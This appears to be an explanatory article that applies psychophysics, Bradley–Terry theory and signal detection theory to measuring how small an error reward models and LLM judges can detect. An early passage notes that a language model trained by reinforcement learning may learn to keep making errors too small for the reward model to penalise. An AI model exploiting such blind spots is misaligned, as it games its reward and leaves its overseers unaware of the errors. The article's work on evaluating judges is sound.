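# Measuring the Discrimination Thresholds of Reward Models and LLM Judges with Psychophysics

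## What is a discrimination threshold, and how could a learned judge have one?

A discrimination threshold is the smallest difference between two stimuli that an observer can tell apart with a stated reliability. The concept belongs to psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on the strength of a stimulus, which Gustav Fechner founded in 1860. Psychophysicists have measured thresholds for properties such as weight, brightness, pitch and line length, mostly in people.

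The same measurement makes sense for a learned judge, a trained model that evaluates answers. The stimulus is a text, and the difference is an error that one text contains and another lacks. The judge's threshold would be the smallest error size that its verdicts reliably reflect.

### Reward models and LLM judges

The two main kinds of learned judge are reward models and LLM judges. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people or an automatic check have marked one as better. This training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the margin (the first answer's score minus the second's) into the probability that the first answer is preferred. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict on one answer or choose between several.

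*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how reward models are used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use the scores to filter training data. In each case, an error too small to change the reward model's score goes unpenalised, and in reinforcement learning the language model may learn to keep making it.

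Developers mostly compare judges by their accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench* (2024) counts a pair as correct when the reward model scores the better answer higher, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) formally defines accuracy as agreement with the true ranking over a particular distribution of answer pairs, so the same judge can have a very different accuracy on other pairs.

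Reward models and LLM judges score lower on a benchmark designed to test subtle errors. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), top reward models had passed 95% on RewardBench, while the best result on the newer RM-Bench was 70.1%, and 56.1% on its hard subset. *RM-Bench* (2024) criticised earlier benchmarks for pairing answers from stronger and weaker models, which leaves subtle errors untested. For its chat questions, one strong model wrote the good answer, and the bad answer contained an inserted error, sometimes a single changed word. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies for the same judges on both benchmarks. The reward model SteerLM-RM-70B scores higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, on RewardBench (88.8% against 86.7%) but lower on RM-Bench (52.5% against 72.5%).

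Smaller errors explain only part of the drop. RM-Bench also varies the style of the answers, so the worse one may be longer or better formatted, and under that interference even leading reward models averaged 46.6%. A judge that merely failed to detect the errors would score about 50%, so a score systematically below that means style pulled verdicts towards the wrong answer.

Malik and colleagues found scores about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but they also changed the task to picking one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score only 25%. Their top-scoring reward model ranged from 66.3% on precise instructions to 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers. An off-topic answer may well be a bigger error than a broken formatting rule, but the benchmark has no scale of error size to check this.

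### Thresholds in human perception

In the classic example of lifted weights, a typical person can just tell 15 grams from 15.5, and 90 grams from 93, according to Macmillan's *Psychophysics*. The smallest detectable increment is called the just noticeable difference (JND). Here the JNDs are 0.5 grams and 3 grams, each one thirtieth of the lighter weight. Ernst Weber found this proportionality in the nineteenth century. Weber's law states it as JND = k·I, where I is the reference intensity and k, the Weber fraction, is a constant for the task. For line lengths, k is closer to one hundredth.

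Weber's law is an approximation, and k depends on how one measures it. In *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects*, experimenters had people compare a standard with nine test masses, seven times each, and took the just noticeable difference as the point where a fitted curve reached 85% correct. The Weber fraction was larger for a 10-gram standard than for a 112-gram one. *The origins of money*, an archaeological study that relies on an estimate of how finely Bronze Age traders could weigh by hand, concludes that no fixed value exists for weight, because the result varies with how people are tested, how the threshold is calculated and the range of weights. For a learned judge, the law would predict that one missing requirement out of five is as easy to detect as two out of ten, but nothing in how a judge is built guarantees this.

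Detection rises smoothly over a range of stimulus strengths, as *A review of human sensory dynamics* explains, although the phrase "just noticeable" suggests a sharp step. A threshold therefore means little without the level of performance that defines it. *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* (Elliott, Nothelfer and colleagues, 2020) gives 50% and 75% as the typical levels. In a choice between two options, the usual level is 75%, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy.

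A person can also be biased towards one response, separately from how finely they discriminate. Suppose someone lifts a 100-gram standard, then a comparison weight, and says which is heavier. If the second object always feels a little heavier than it is, they might judge a 97-gram comparison heavier half the time, making 97 grams the point of subjective equality. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, stress that in this type of task the location of the curve measures bias, and its steepness measures how detectable the difference is. Similarly, if an LLM judge favours whichever answer comes first, that answer could omit one requirement and still win half its comparisons.

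### The psychometric function

The curve behind all of these quantities is the psychometric function, which gives the probability of a response, such as a correct choice, at each stimulus strength x. Its general form is

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x; α, β).

F rises from 0 to 1, usually in an S shape. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) names the logistic, the cumulative Gaussian and the Weibull as the common choices. The guess rate γ sets the floor of the curve. The lapse rate λ is the rate of wrong responses that remains even when the stimulus is very strong, so the ceiling is 1 − λ. Inside F, α moves the curve left or right and β controls how steeply it rises.

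For example, suppose a user asks for a notice about an office move that must give the new address, the date, a contact name, the parking arrangements and the opening hours. One answer contains all five items. There are also five flawed versions. The first omits the opening hours, the second also omits the parking arrangements, and so on until the fifth omits every required item. The error magnitude x is the number of missing items. On each trial, a judge chooses between the complete notice and one of the flawed ones.

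In this example, γ is 0.5 because a guess between two answers is right half the time, λ is 0.02, and F is the Weibull function, F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/α)^β). The table gives the resulting accuracy over many requests of this type for two imaginary judges, A with α = 2 and β = 2, and B with α = 1.85 and β = 4.

| Requirements missing | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (two complete notices) | 50% | 50% |
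| 1 | 61% | 54% |
| 2 | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |
| 4 | 97% | 98% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% |

Both judges reach 75% at about 1.7 missing requirements, so they have the same threshold. (This threshold differs from the Weibull parameter α; at x = α, judge A is already at 80%.) But their slopes differ. Judge B goes from near guessing to its ceiling within two steps, while judge A improves gradually and does better when only one requirement is missing. A developer who cares about small errors should therefore prefer A, but couldn't tell this from the threshold alone.

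The table also explains much of the trouble with benchmark scores, because the same judge's accuracy depends on which pairs it is given. Judge A's accuracy is 97.5% on equal numbers of pairs with four and five requirements missing, but 70.5% on equal numbers with one and two missing.

Leaving the lapse rate, λ, out of the model can ruin the fit. Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function I* gives an example with six blocks of 50 trials. On the last trial at the strongest stimulus, the observer blinks and guesses wrong, which lowers the score for that block from 100% to 98% correct. If the fit assumes that λ is zero, this one response cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because the curve has to flatten to accommodate an error at high stimulus strength. The slope hardly changes if λ is allowed to vary.

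An observer may miss even the easiest item tested because that item is still too hard, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* reserves the term "lapse" for errors that persist at the ceiling of the curve. Only five requirements can be removed from the office notice. If a judge is right 90% of the time when all five are missing, we can't tell from the data whether it lapses on 10% of trials or has a shallow curve that would have kept rising if more could be removed. A judge with a lapse rate of 25% or more never reaches 75% correct, so it has no threshold in the usual sense, however well it might discriminate on the remaining trials.

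### Yes/no tasks and forced choice

Experimenters collect such curves with two main tasks. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022), a study of 306 people, describes both. In a yes/no task, the observer gets one stimulus per trial and reports whether the signal is present. Usually half the trials contain no signal. In two-alternative forced choice, the observer gets two stimuli and must pick the one that contains the signal.

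Pointwise judging is a yes/no task in which the judge accepts or rejects a single answer. For example, the judge reads one office notice and reports whether anything is missing. Pairwise judging is a forced choice between two answers, provided that the judge cannot declare a tie. A reward model can make a forced choice by comparing its scores for two answers, or give a yes/no verdict using a cutoff below which an answer fails. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the two answers cannot affect the comparison.

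The meaning of γ depends on the task. In forced choice among m options, the task fixes γ, generally at 1/m, which is why guessing scores 50% on RewardBench and 25% on most of RewardBench 2. In a yes/no task, γ is the false-alarm rate, or how often the observer reports a signal when there is none, and it depends on how readily the observer reports signals. An LLM judge that rejects 20% of complete notices has a γ of 0.2. A stricter prompt might make the judge reject more flawed notices and more complete ones, which would look like better detection if only the hit rate were measured. Signal detection theory measures discrimination (d′) separately from the criterion, which is the amount of evidence the judge requires before it gives a particular response.

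Nichols and colleagues regard yes/no tasks as exceptionally prone to such response bias, and two-alternative forced choice as much less prone to it when the order of presentation is random and balanced. The same reasoning applies to learned judges. A judge's general readiness to report errors doesn't favour either of two answers, but the judge may still prefer whichever answer comes first, so the experimenter has to present each pair in both orders.

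Allowing ties changes what a 75% threshold means. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) let their judges answer "tie" and counted every tie as a miss when one answer was better. A judge that always ties then scores 0%, so 75% is no longer halfway between guessing and perfection. A threshold measured this way is still useful, but it is not the same quantity as a threshold from a true forced choice.

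### The judge as an observer

The ladder of office notices follows the design of an experiment by Usami and colleagues. They built ten tasks with five requirements each and wrote answers that met nested sets of those requirements, so the better answer in any pair met every requirement the worse one did and at least one more. They showed judges pairs with gaps of one to five requirements, in both orders, and looked for the smallest gap at which a judge chose the better answer at least 75% of the time. At a gap of one, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 61% of trials and Qwen2.5-14B in all of them. Qwen2.5-14B's threshold is therefore at most one requirement, but the experiment can't show whether it is lower. Testing that would require pairs that differ by an error smaller than a missing requirement.

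The observer in such an experiment is the whole judge configuration, which Usami and colleagues define as the model checkpoint together with its chat template, rubric, decoder, output parser and serving software. They treat a change in any of these as a new configuration. A threshold measured under one rubric may not hold under another.

The response can be a verdict or, with a reward model, a margin. Human experiments have no direct counterpart to the margin, because the experimenter cannot measure how heavy an object felt and must infer it from choices. With a reward model, one can plot the margin against error magnitude, and separately plot the probability of preference against the margin. The psychometric function in the table above relates accuracy to error magnitude, so it differs from both plots. Knowing that the margin grows steadily with the number of missing requirements is not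 enough to determine a threshold, because accuracy also depends on how widely the margins scatter.

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, attributes that scatter in an observer's evidence partly to the stimulus and partly to the observer. For a learned judge, item noise is the variation in its evidence across examples with the same error magnitude, and internal noise is the variation in its response to repeats of the same example.

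A person who compares the same two weights a hundred times will give a mixture of answers. A reward model with fixed parameters returns essentially the same two scores each time, so its internal noise is close to zero and the gradual rise in its curve comes from item noise. If such a model is 61% accurate at one missing requirement, it ranks about 61 of every 100 pairs correctly and gets the same 39 wrong each time. Its threshold therefore depends on both the model and the set of test items, and the experimenter needs new pairs to improve the estimate because repeating a pair adds nothing.

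## What shape of curve does reward-model theory predict?

Most reward models learn from human choices through the Bradley–Terry model, whose mathematics gives the ideal margin for any pair of answers. Theory can therefore predict some features of a judge's curves before any experiment. The S-shaped curve in the Bradley–Terry formula is not the psychometric function, though the two are easy to confuse.

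### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 for experiments such as taste tests, in which people compare products two at a time. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, restates it, each item i has a positive worth π_i, and a person picks i over j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess players in 1929. Writing r for the logarithm of the worth gives the form that reward modelling uses:

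P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_A − r_B is the margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, a margin of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Agresti (1992) gives the equivalent logit form, in which the margin is the log-odds of choosing A, log(P(A over B)/P(B over A)).

One of Bradley's examples is a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters chose version 2 over version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons. The fitted worths are 0.519 for version 2 and 0.108 for version 1, which give a margin of 1.57 and predict 116 choices out of 140. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but their fitted worths of 0.229 and 0.143 predict that 62% of tasters would choose version 3.

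A reward model has to make many more predictions than a leaderboard does, from far fewer comparisons per item. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe a public leaderboard on which each of 130 language models took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to infer its score from the text, using what it has learned from other answers.

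For each training pair, the loss is −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where w is the answer the annotator preferred and l is the other one. Suppose that a fraction p of people prefer A to B. The expected loss at margin m is then

L(m) = −p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln σ(−m),

and its derivative is σ(m) − p. The loss is lowest where σ(m) = p, which means m = ln(p/(1 − p)). At the optimum, then, the margin equals the log-odds of the human choice. If 80% of people prefer A, the ideal margin is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and if 99% do, it is 4.60. If everyone prefers A, there is no finite optimum, because a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further.

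Sun and colleagues prove that, given certain smoothness conditions, a neural network's margins converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The convergence is much weaker for pairs where most people prefer the same response, because a small error in the estimated preference probability p becomes an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the margin. An error of one percentage point shifts the margin by 0.04 when people are evenly split, but by about 1 when 99% of them agree. Margins for responses with gross errors will therefore be less reliable than margins for responses with subtle ones, even in a well-trained model.

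The unit of the margin also depends on the annotators. In one model that Sun and colleagues use, annotators order a pair correctly with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true quality gap and β describes how consistent the annotators are. The ideal margin is then βΔ, so annotators who are twice as consistent double every margin for the same answers. A margin of 2 from one reward model may therefore reflect a different quality gap than a margin of 2 from another. Sun and colleagues also train ordinary classifiers to label each answer separately as a winner or a loser. These reward models can rank answers well, but the difference between two of their scores is not the log-odds of a choice between those two answers.

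The formula can also describe LLM judges. When the margin is near zero, a judge should pick each response about half the time, so *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) treats reversals on close pairs as expected. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant to the margin to represent position bias.

### Thurstone's normal curve and Luce's choice axiom

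The psychologist Louis Thurstone had developed a similar theory in 1927, starting from the inconsistency of a single observer. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed that a handwriting specimen, for example, produces a momentary impression of excellence, which fluctuates around a typical value. He called the standard deviation of these fluctuations the discriminal dispersion. The observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. With typical values S₁ and S₂, dispersions s₁ and s₂, and a correlation ρ between the fluctuations, this gives

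P(1 over 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂)/√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. In the simplest version, Case V, the dispersions are equal and the correlation is zero, so the denominator is √2 times the common dispersion. Thurstone didn't claim to have discovered that impressions are normally distributed. He defined the psychological scale as the spacing that makes them so, and suggested that others try different distributions.

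R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom of 1959 states, without reference to hidden impressions, that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If someone chooses coffee twice as often as tea, offering milk as well may make both less likely, but coffee should remain twice as likely as tea. As Yellott (1977) explains in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, the axiom implies that every option has a scale value and that the probability of choosing it is its share of the total value on offer. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that, for experiments that use only pairs, the classical foundation is instead Luce's product rule, which requires odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons.

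Suppose that 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. In Luce's theory the odds multiply, giving 3 × 3 = 9, so 90% should prefer A to C. Thurstone's Case V predicts 91%. Such small differences are typical. Yellott reports that Luce published a table showing almost identical predictions for pairs. Thurstone's theory becomes equivalent to Luce's for pairs if the difference between the momentary impressions follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly derives Bradley–Terry for reward models, as a special case of a model in which each answer has a distribution of possible scores.

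The theories differ more when nearly everyone agrees. If annotators follow Thurstone's model, quality gaps of one, two and three standard deviations of the difference in impressions lead 84.1%, 97.7% and 99.87% of them to choose the better answer. The corresponding log-odds are 1.67, 3.76 and 6.61. Ideal Bradley–Terry margins would then grow slightly faster than the quality gap, only because the training formula assumes a logistic curve while annotators follow a normal one. This would be hard to detect in practice, because it depends on rare wrong choices, which lapses of attention can also cause.

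### Three different curves

The three relationships introduced in the previous section have different axes:

| Curve | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| Margin curve | Error magnitude | Reward model's score for the sound answer minus its score for the flawed one |
| Preference curve | Margin | Probability of choosing the answer with the higher score, according to σ |
| Accuracy curve (the psychometric function) | Error magnitude | Share of pairs in which the judge picks the sound answer |

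The preference curve is S-shaped by definition and is the same for every Bradley–Terry reward model, so it contains no information about how a particular model responds to errors. The margin curve does show how the model responds, but the formula doesn't restrict its shape. If each missing requirement in the office notice lowers the score by 0.8, for example, the margin curve is a straight line with no ceiling. The other two curves flatten because they show probabilities, which can't exceed 1. A straight margin curve is therefore consistent with the theory, and an S-shaped one would need further explanation.

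Vision scientists similarly distinguish an observer's transducer, which converts a stimulus into an internal response, from the noise added to that response. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* (May and Solomon, 2013) derives the psychometric function from these two components. The transducer corresponds to the margin curve. The paper also proves that, as discrimination improves, forced-choice performance usually approaches what a linear transducer would give, whatever the real transducer is. The accuracy curve of a very good judge may therefore reveal little about the shape of its margin curve.

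The next table shows the accuracy that three margin curves would produce. The margin always has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, and its mean is 0.8 when one requirement is missing. With x missing requirements, the mean margin is 0.8x for the linear curve, 0.8√x for the compressive curve, and 1.2(1 − 3^(−x)) for the saturating curve, which never exceeds 1.2.

| Requirements missing | Linear: margin, accuracy | Compressive: margin, accuracy | Saturating: margin, accuracy |
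|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 79% | 0.80, 79% | 0.80, 79% |
| 2 | 1.60, 95% | 1.13, 87% | 1.07, 86% |
| 3 | 2.40, 99% | 1.39, 92% | 1.16, 88% |
| 4 | 3.20, 99.9% | 1.60, 95% | 1.19, 88% |
| 5 | 4.00, >99.9% | 1.79, 96% | 1.20, 88% |

If the margin is linear, the fifth omission adds as much to it as the first, and accuracy approaches 100% quickly. If it is compressive, later omissions add less and accuracy rises more slowly. If it saturates, accuracy levels off at about 88%. A psychometric function fitted to those results would have a lapse rate of 12%, even though none of the errors come from lapses of attention. Training a language model on the saturating reward would also barely discourage a fourth or fifth omission once three requirements are missing. Yet the 75% thresholds are close together, at 0.84 missing requirements for the linear margin, 0.71 for the compressive one and 0.75 for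 the saturating one.

Even the linear margin produces only the upper half of an S in this table, with accuracy rising fastest where the error is smallest. The lower half appears if the horizontal axis also includes negative values, for pairs in which the other answer contains the error. Imaginary judge A in the earlier table instead improved more between one and two omissions than between zero and one. If the scatter is constant, that pattern requires a margin that accelerates at first. Judge A's accuracies of 61%, 80% and 93% correspond to mean margins of about 0.27, 0.85 and 1.47 standard deviations.

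These inferences depend on the scatter of the margins being constant. Sun and colleagues point out that for many purposes a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, so any strictly increasing transformation of its scores would work equally well. Such a transformation could make a straight margin curve saturate without changing any verdicts, because it also changes the scatter.

### How annotator lapses cap the margin

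Human annotators lapse too, and their lapses end up in the training labels. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short clips of a software agent's behaviour. The paper's model of these annotators allowed for a 10% chance that they choose at random, according to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which notes that the earlier paper never explained the figure. Half of random choices are right by luck, so the modelled annotators choose the worse option at least 5% of the time, however bad it is. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that trains agents on simulated human preferences, includes a teacher whose choice flips with probability ε. Setting ε to 5% would give the same 95% ceiling on accuracy.

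If people choose the better answer at most 95% of the time (a lapse rate of 5%), their log-odds can't exceed ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94, so the ideal margin levels off there. The cap would be 4.60 for a lapse rate of 1% and 2.20 for 10%.

Suppose each missing requirement would add 1.5 to the log-odds if annotators never lapsed. The margins against the complete notice would then be 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 and 7.5 for one to five omissions. If 10% of choices are random, the ideal margins become 1.30, 2.28, 2.75, 2.90 and 2.93. The curve is almost flat after three omissions, even though attentive annotators in this example notice every omission. Saturation in a real margin curve might therefore come from the labels rather than a limit on what the reward model can detect.

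A cap on the margin does not by itself limit accuracy. A reward model with a margin of 2.94 on every pair would rank every pair correctly, even though 5% of its training labels were wrong. The cap lowers accuracy only if the margins vary widely around it. With a mean margin of 2.94, accuracy is 99.8% if the standard deviation is 1, and 93% if it is 2.

Developers can remove the cap by including lapses in the training formula. If the formula is P = 0.05 + 0.9σ(m), the margins that minimise the loss in this example return to 1.5, 3, 4.5 and so on. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes a version that uses the data to estimate the chance that a choice is random.

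With the ordinary formula, a reward model can't match every capped log-odds, because it has only one score for each answer. In the example, the complete notice would have to score 2.75 higher than the one with three omissions and 2.93 higher than the one with five. The two flawed notices would then differ by only 0.18, which implies that 55% of people prefer the one with three omissions, when in fact 91% would. If the training data include all these comparisons, the fitted scores will be a compromise, and the largest margins may exceed 2.94. A margin of 4 therefore doesn't prove that the annotators lapsed less than 5% of the time.

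### Where the randomness comes from

A finished reward model is right on some pairs and wrong on others at the same error magnitude because of item noise, which enters when the experimenter selects the pairs. Disagreement and lapses among annotators determine the ideal margin, but they do not explain this variation.

Let M be the margin for a randomly selected pair with error magnitude x. Across such pairs, M has mean m(x) and standard deviation s. If M is normally distributed, it equals m(x) + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The model is correct when M is above zero, which happens when Z is greater than −m(x)/s. Therefore

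accuracy = Φ(m(x)/s).

This has the same form as Thurstone's law, except that s describes item noise rather than the internal noise described by his dispersion. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning to analyze reward models that score equally good answers differently. They write the reward as a linear function of true quality plus noise. They explain that the noise is a fixed function of the answer but can be treated as random when answers are drawn from a distribution.

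With m(x) = 0.8x and s = 1, as in the linear column above, accuracy is Φ(0.8) = 0.79 at one missing requirement and Φ(1.6) = 0.95 at two. Accuracy reaches 75% where 0.8x = 0.674, so the threshold is about 0.84 missing requirements, a value interpolated between zero and one.

Thurstone's formula also shows that s depends on how much individual scores vary and how strongly the two scores are correlated. Suppose the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 3, mostly because some requests get higher scores than others. If the experimenter makes the flawed notice by deleting one line from the complete one, the two scores will be highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.95, s is only 0.95, and a mean margin of 0.8 gives 80% accuracy. If the two notices came from unrelated requests, with no correlation, s would be 4.24 and accuracy would fall to 57%, even with the same reward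 model and the same average effect of the omission. A threshold measured on edited copies may therefore be much lower than one measured on independently written answers.

The scatter may also grow with the error. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, whose dispersions increase by half at each step. The distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B, yet observers should choose the better specimen 71% of the time in both comparisons. Similarly, if a reward model's mean margin and its scatter both doubled when the number of omissions doubled, its accuracy would not improve. If the margins are far from normally distributed, Φ(m/s) is the wrong formula, and the experimenter should instead count the share of margins above zero.

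As an alternative to noise, Zhang derives S-shaped choice curves from a decision maker who weighs the benefit of a correct choice against the effort of gathering information, and predicts a steeper curve when that benefit is larger. A standard reward model does not make this trade-off when it scores an answer, so item noise is the more natural explanation for its curve.

### What the mismatch means for calibration

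In the worked example, the mean margin at one missing requirement is 0.8, and the model ranks 79% of pairs correctly. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a margin of 0.8 into a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69. This is the predicted share of people who would choose the complete notice, so it can differ from the model's accuracy. If exactly 69% of people preferred the complete notice in every pair, a perfect Bradley–Terry model would have a margin of 0.8 on every pair and an accuracy of 100%.

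The mismatch becomes a calibration error if someone reads σ(margin) as the probability that the model's verdict is correct, for example to decide which comparisons a person should check. At one missing requirement, the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0.8 when the first answer is complete and −0.8 when it is flawed. If both orders are equally likely beforehand, the true log-odds that the first answer is better equal the log of the ratio of the two densities, which is 1.6M at a margin M. A margin of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a 78% probability that the first answer is better, while σ(0.8) gives only 69%. The model is underconfident, and multiplying its scores by 1.6 would correct this without changing any verdict.

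In general, the correction factor is 2m/s², so the margins are already calibrated when s² = 2m. Speaker-recognition researchers know this condition well because they also have to convert scores into probabilities. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, showed that if calibrated log-likelihood ratios are normally distributed under one of two hypotheses, they must also be normally distributed under the other, and that the recogniser's discrimination performance determines the means and variances of both distributions. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) states explicitly that the variance is twice the mean.

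In the example, no single correction works for every error magnitude, because the factor is 1.6x, which is 1.6 at one omission and 3.2 at two. For errors smaller than about 0.6 of an omission, the factor is below 1, which means the model is overconfident. A test set with a suitable mix of subtle and gross errors could make these deviations cancel, so that the model looks well calibrated overall even though it is overconfident on the subtle errors and underconfident on the gross ones.

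## How do d′ and the criterion separate sensitivity from bias?

Signal detection theory describes a judge that gathers evidence of an error and reports one when the evidence passes a cutoff. The judge's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the evidence from sound answers and the evidence from flawed ones, and its criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff between them. The theory grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s. Landy mentions applications to baggage screening and medical tests as well as perception.

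### Two distributions and a cutoff

Suppose an LLM judge reads one office notice at a time and reports whether a required item is missing. The theory treats its evidence of an omission as a single number. Flawed notices tend to produce higher values than complete ones, but both kinds vary from notice to notice and the two distributions overlap. The judge reports an error whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff k, which leads to four outcomes:

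| | Judge reports an error | Judge accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer | Hit | Miss |
| Sound answer | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F contain all the information in this table, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F. Lowering the cutoff raises both H and F.

In the standard version of the theory, both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit. Put the mean for sound answers at 0 and the mean for flawed answers at d′. Evidence from a sound answer exceeds k with probability Φ(−k), so z(F) = −k, where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve Φ. For flawed answers, z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other gives

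d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The criterion is the distance from the midpoint between the two means to the cutoff:

c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Here "yes" means reporting an error, so a negative c describes a judge that needs little evidence to report one. If "yes" instead means accepting the answer, d′ stays the same but c changes sign. Definitions of c also differ. Landy measures it from the mean for "no signal" trials, which makes it equal to k. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, omit the factor −½, so their positive values correspond to negative ones here.

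### Three judges with the same accuracy

The following imaginary judges all score 75% on a test with equal numbers of sound and flawed answers.

| Judge | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.40 | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Lenient | 0.60 | 0.10 | 75% | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| Neutral | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |

The strict and lenient judges discriminate equally well, and better than the neutral judge. They lose accuracy because their criteria are away from zero. If the strict judge's criterion moved to zero, its accuracy would rise to Φ(1.53/2), or about 78%. The neutral judge's criterion is already at zero, so it could become more accurate only by discriminating better.

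Real models show the same pattern. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models recognise when a situation calls for action. On one tool-use benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate), at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

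A criterion of zero is best when sound and flawed answers are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In general, Landy's formula gives the ideal c as (ln β)/d′, where β is the number of sound answers per flawed one if both mistakes are equally bad. If one notice in ten is flawed, β is 9, and a judge with d′ = 1.53 should have c = 1.43. It would then catch only 25% of the flawed notices, and its accuracy would be 91%, barely better than the 90% it would get by accepting everything. If missing a flaw is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that offsets the rarity of flaws, and the ideal c is zero again. A developer therefore can't tell from c alone whether a judge is badly adjusted.

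Threshold experiments mix several error magnitudes, which makes c misleading in another way. Suppose a judge's cutoff lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean for complete notices, so its false-alarm rate is 10%. If d′ is 1 for one missing item and 3 for three, the hit rates are 39% and 96%. The formula then gives c = +0.78 for one missing item and −0.22 for three, although only the midpoint has moved and the cutoff has not. Landy's version, −z(F), stays at 1.28, so it suits experiments with several error magnitudes better. Dong and colleagues point out that values of c from different benchmarks are not comparable either, because each benchmark has its own mix of examples.

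### Position bias as a criterion

In pairwise judging, let "yes" mean choosing the first answer. H is then the rate of choosing the first answer when it is better, and F is the rate of choosing it when it is worse. If each answer contributes independent evidence with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. Its mean is d′ when the first answer is better and −d′ when it is worse. In units of their own spread, the two distributions are therefore 2d′/√2 = √2 d′ apart, which means that

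d′ = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2.

The formula for c is unchanged, and a negative value now means the judge favours whichever answer comes first. Landy notes that people frequently prefer one of the two positions, although psychologists often describe forced choice as free of bias.

Suppose an LLM judge chooses the first answer in 90% of trials where that answer is better and in 30% where it is worse. Its accuracy over both orders is 80%, its d′ is (1.28 + 0.52)/√2 = 1.28, and its c is −0.38. Without the position bias, its accuracy would be Φ(1.28/√2), or about 82%, so the bias lowers accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. But if c were −1.2 at the same d′, the judge would choose the first answer 98% of the time when that answer was better and 62% when it was worse, and its accuracy would fall to 68%.

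Bias can make a judge's threshold look too high if the threshold is defined as 75% correct. In an unbiased forced choice, 75% correct corresponds to d′ = 0.95. The heavily biased judge has a d′ well above that but still scores below 75%. An experimenter can avoid this problem by defining the threshold as the error magnitude at which d′ reaches 0.95. Presenting every pair in both orders makes H and F measurable, but averaging the accuracies from the two orders does not recover the accuracy lost to bias. Without internal noise, the judge reverses its verdict when the order is swapped on exactly those pairs where the difference in evidence is smaller than its position bias.

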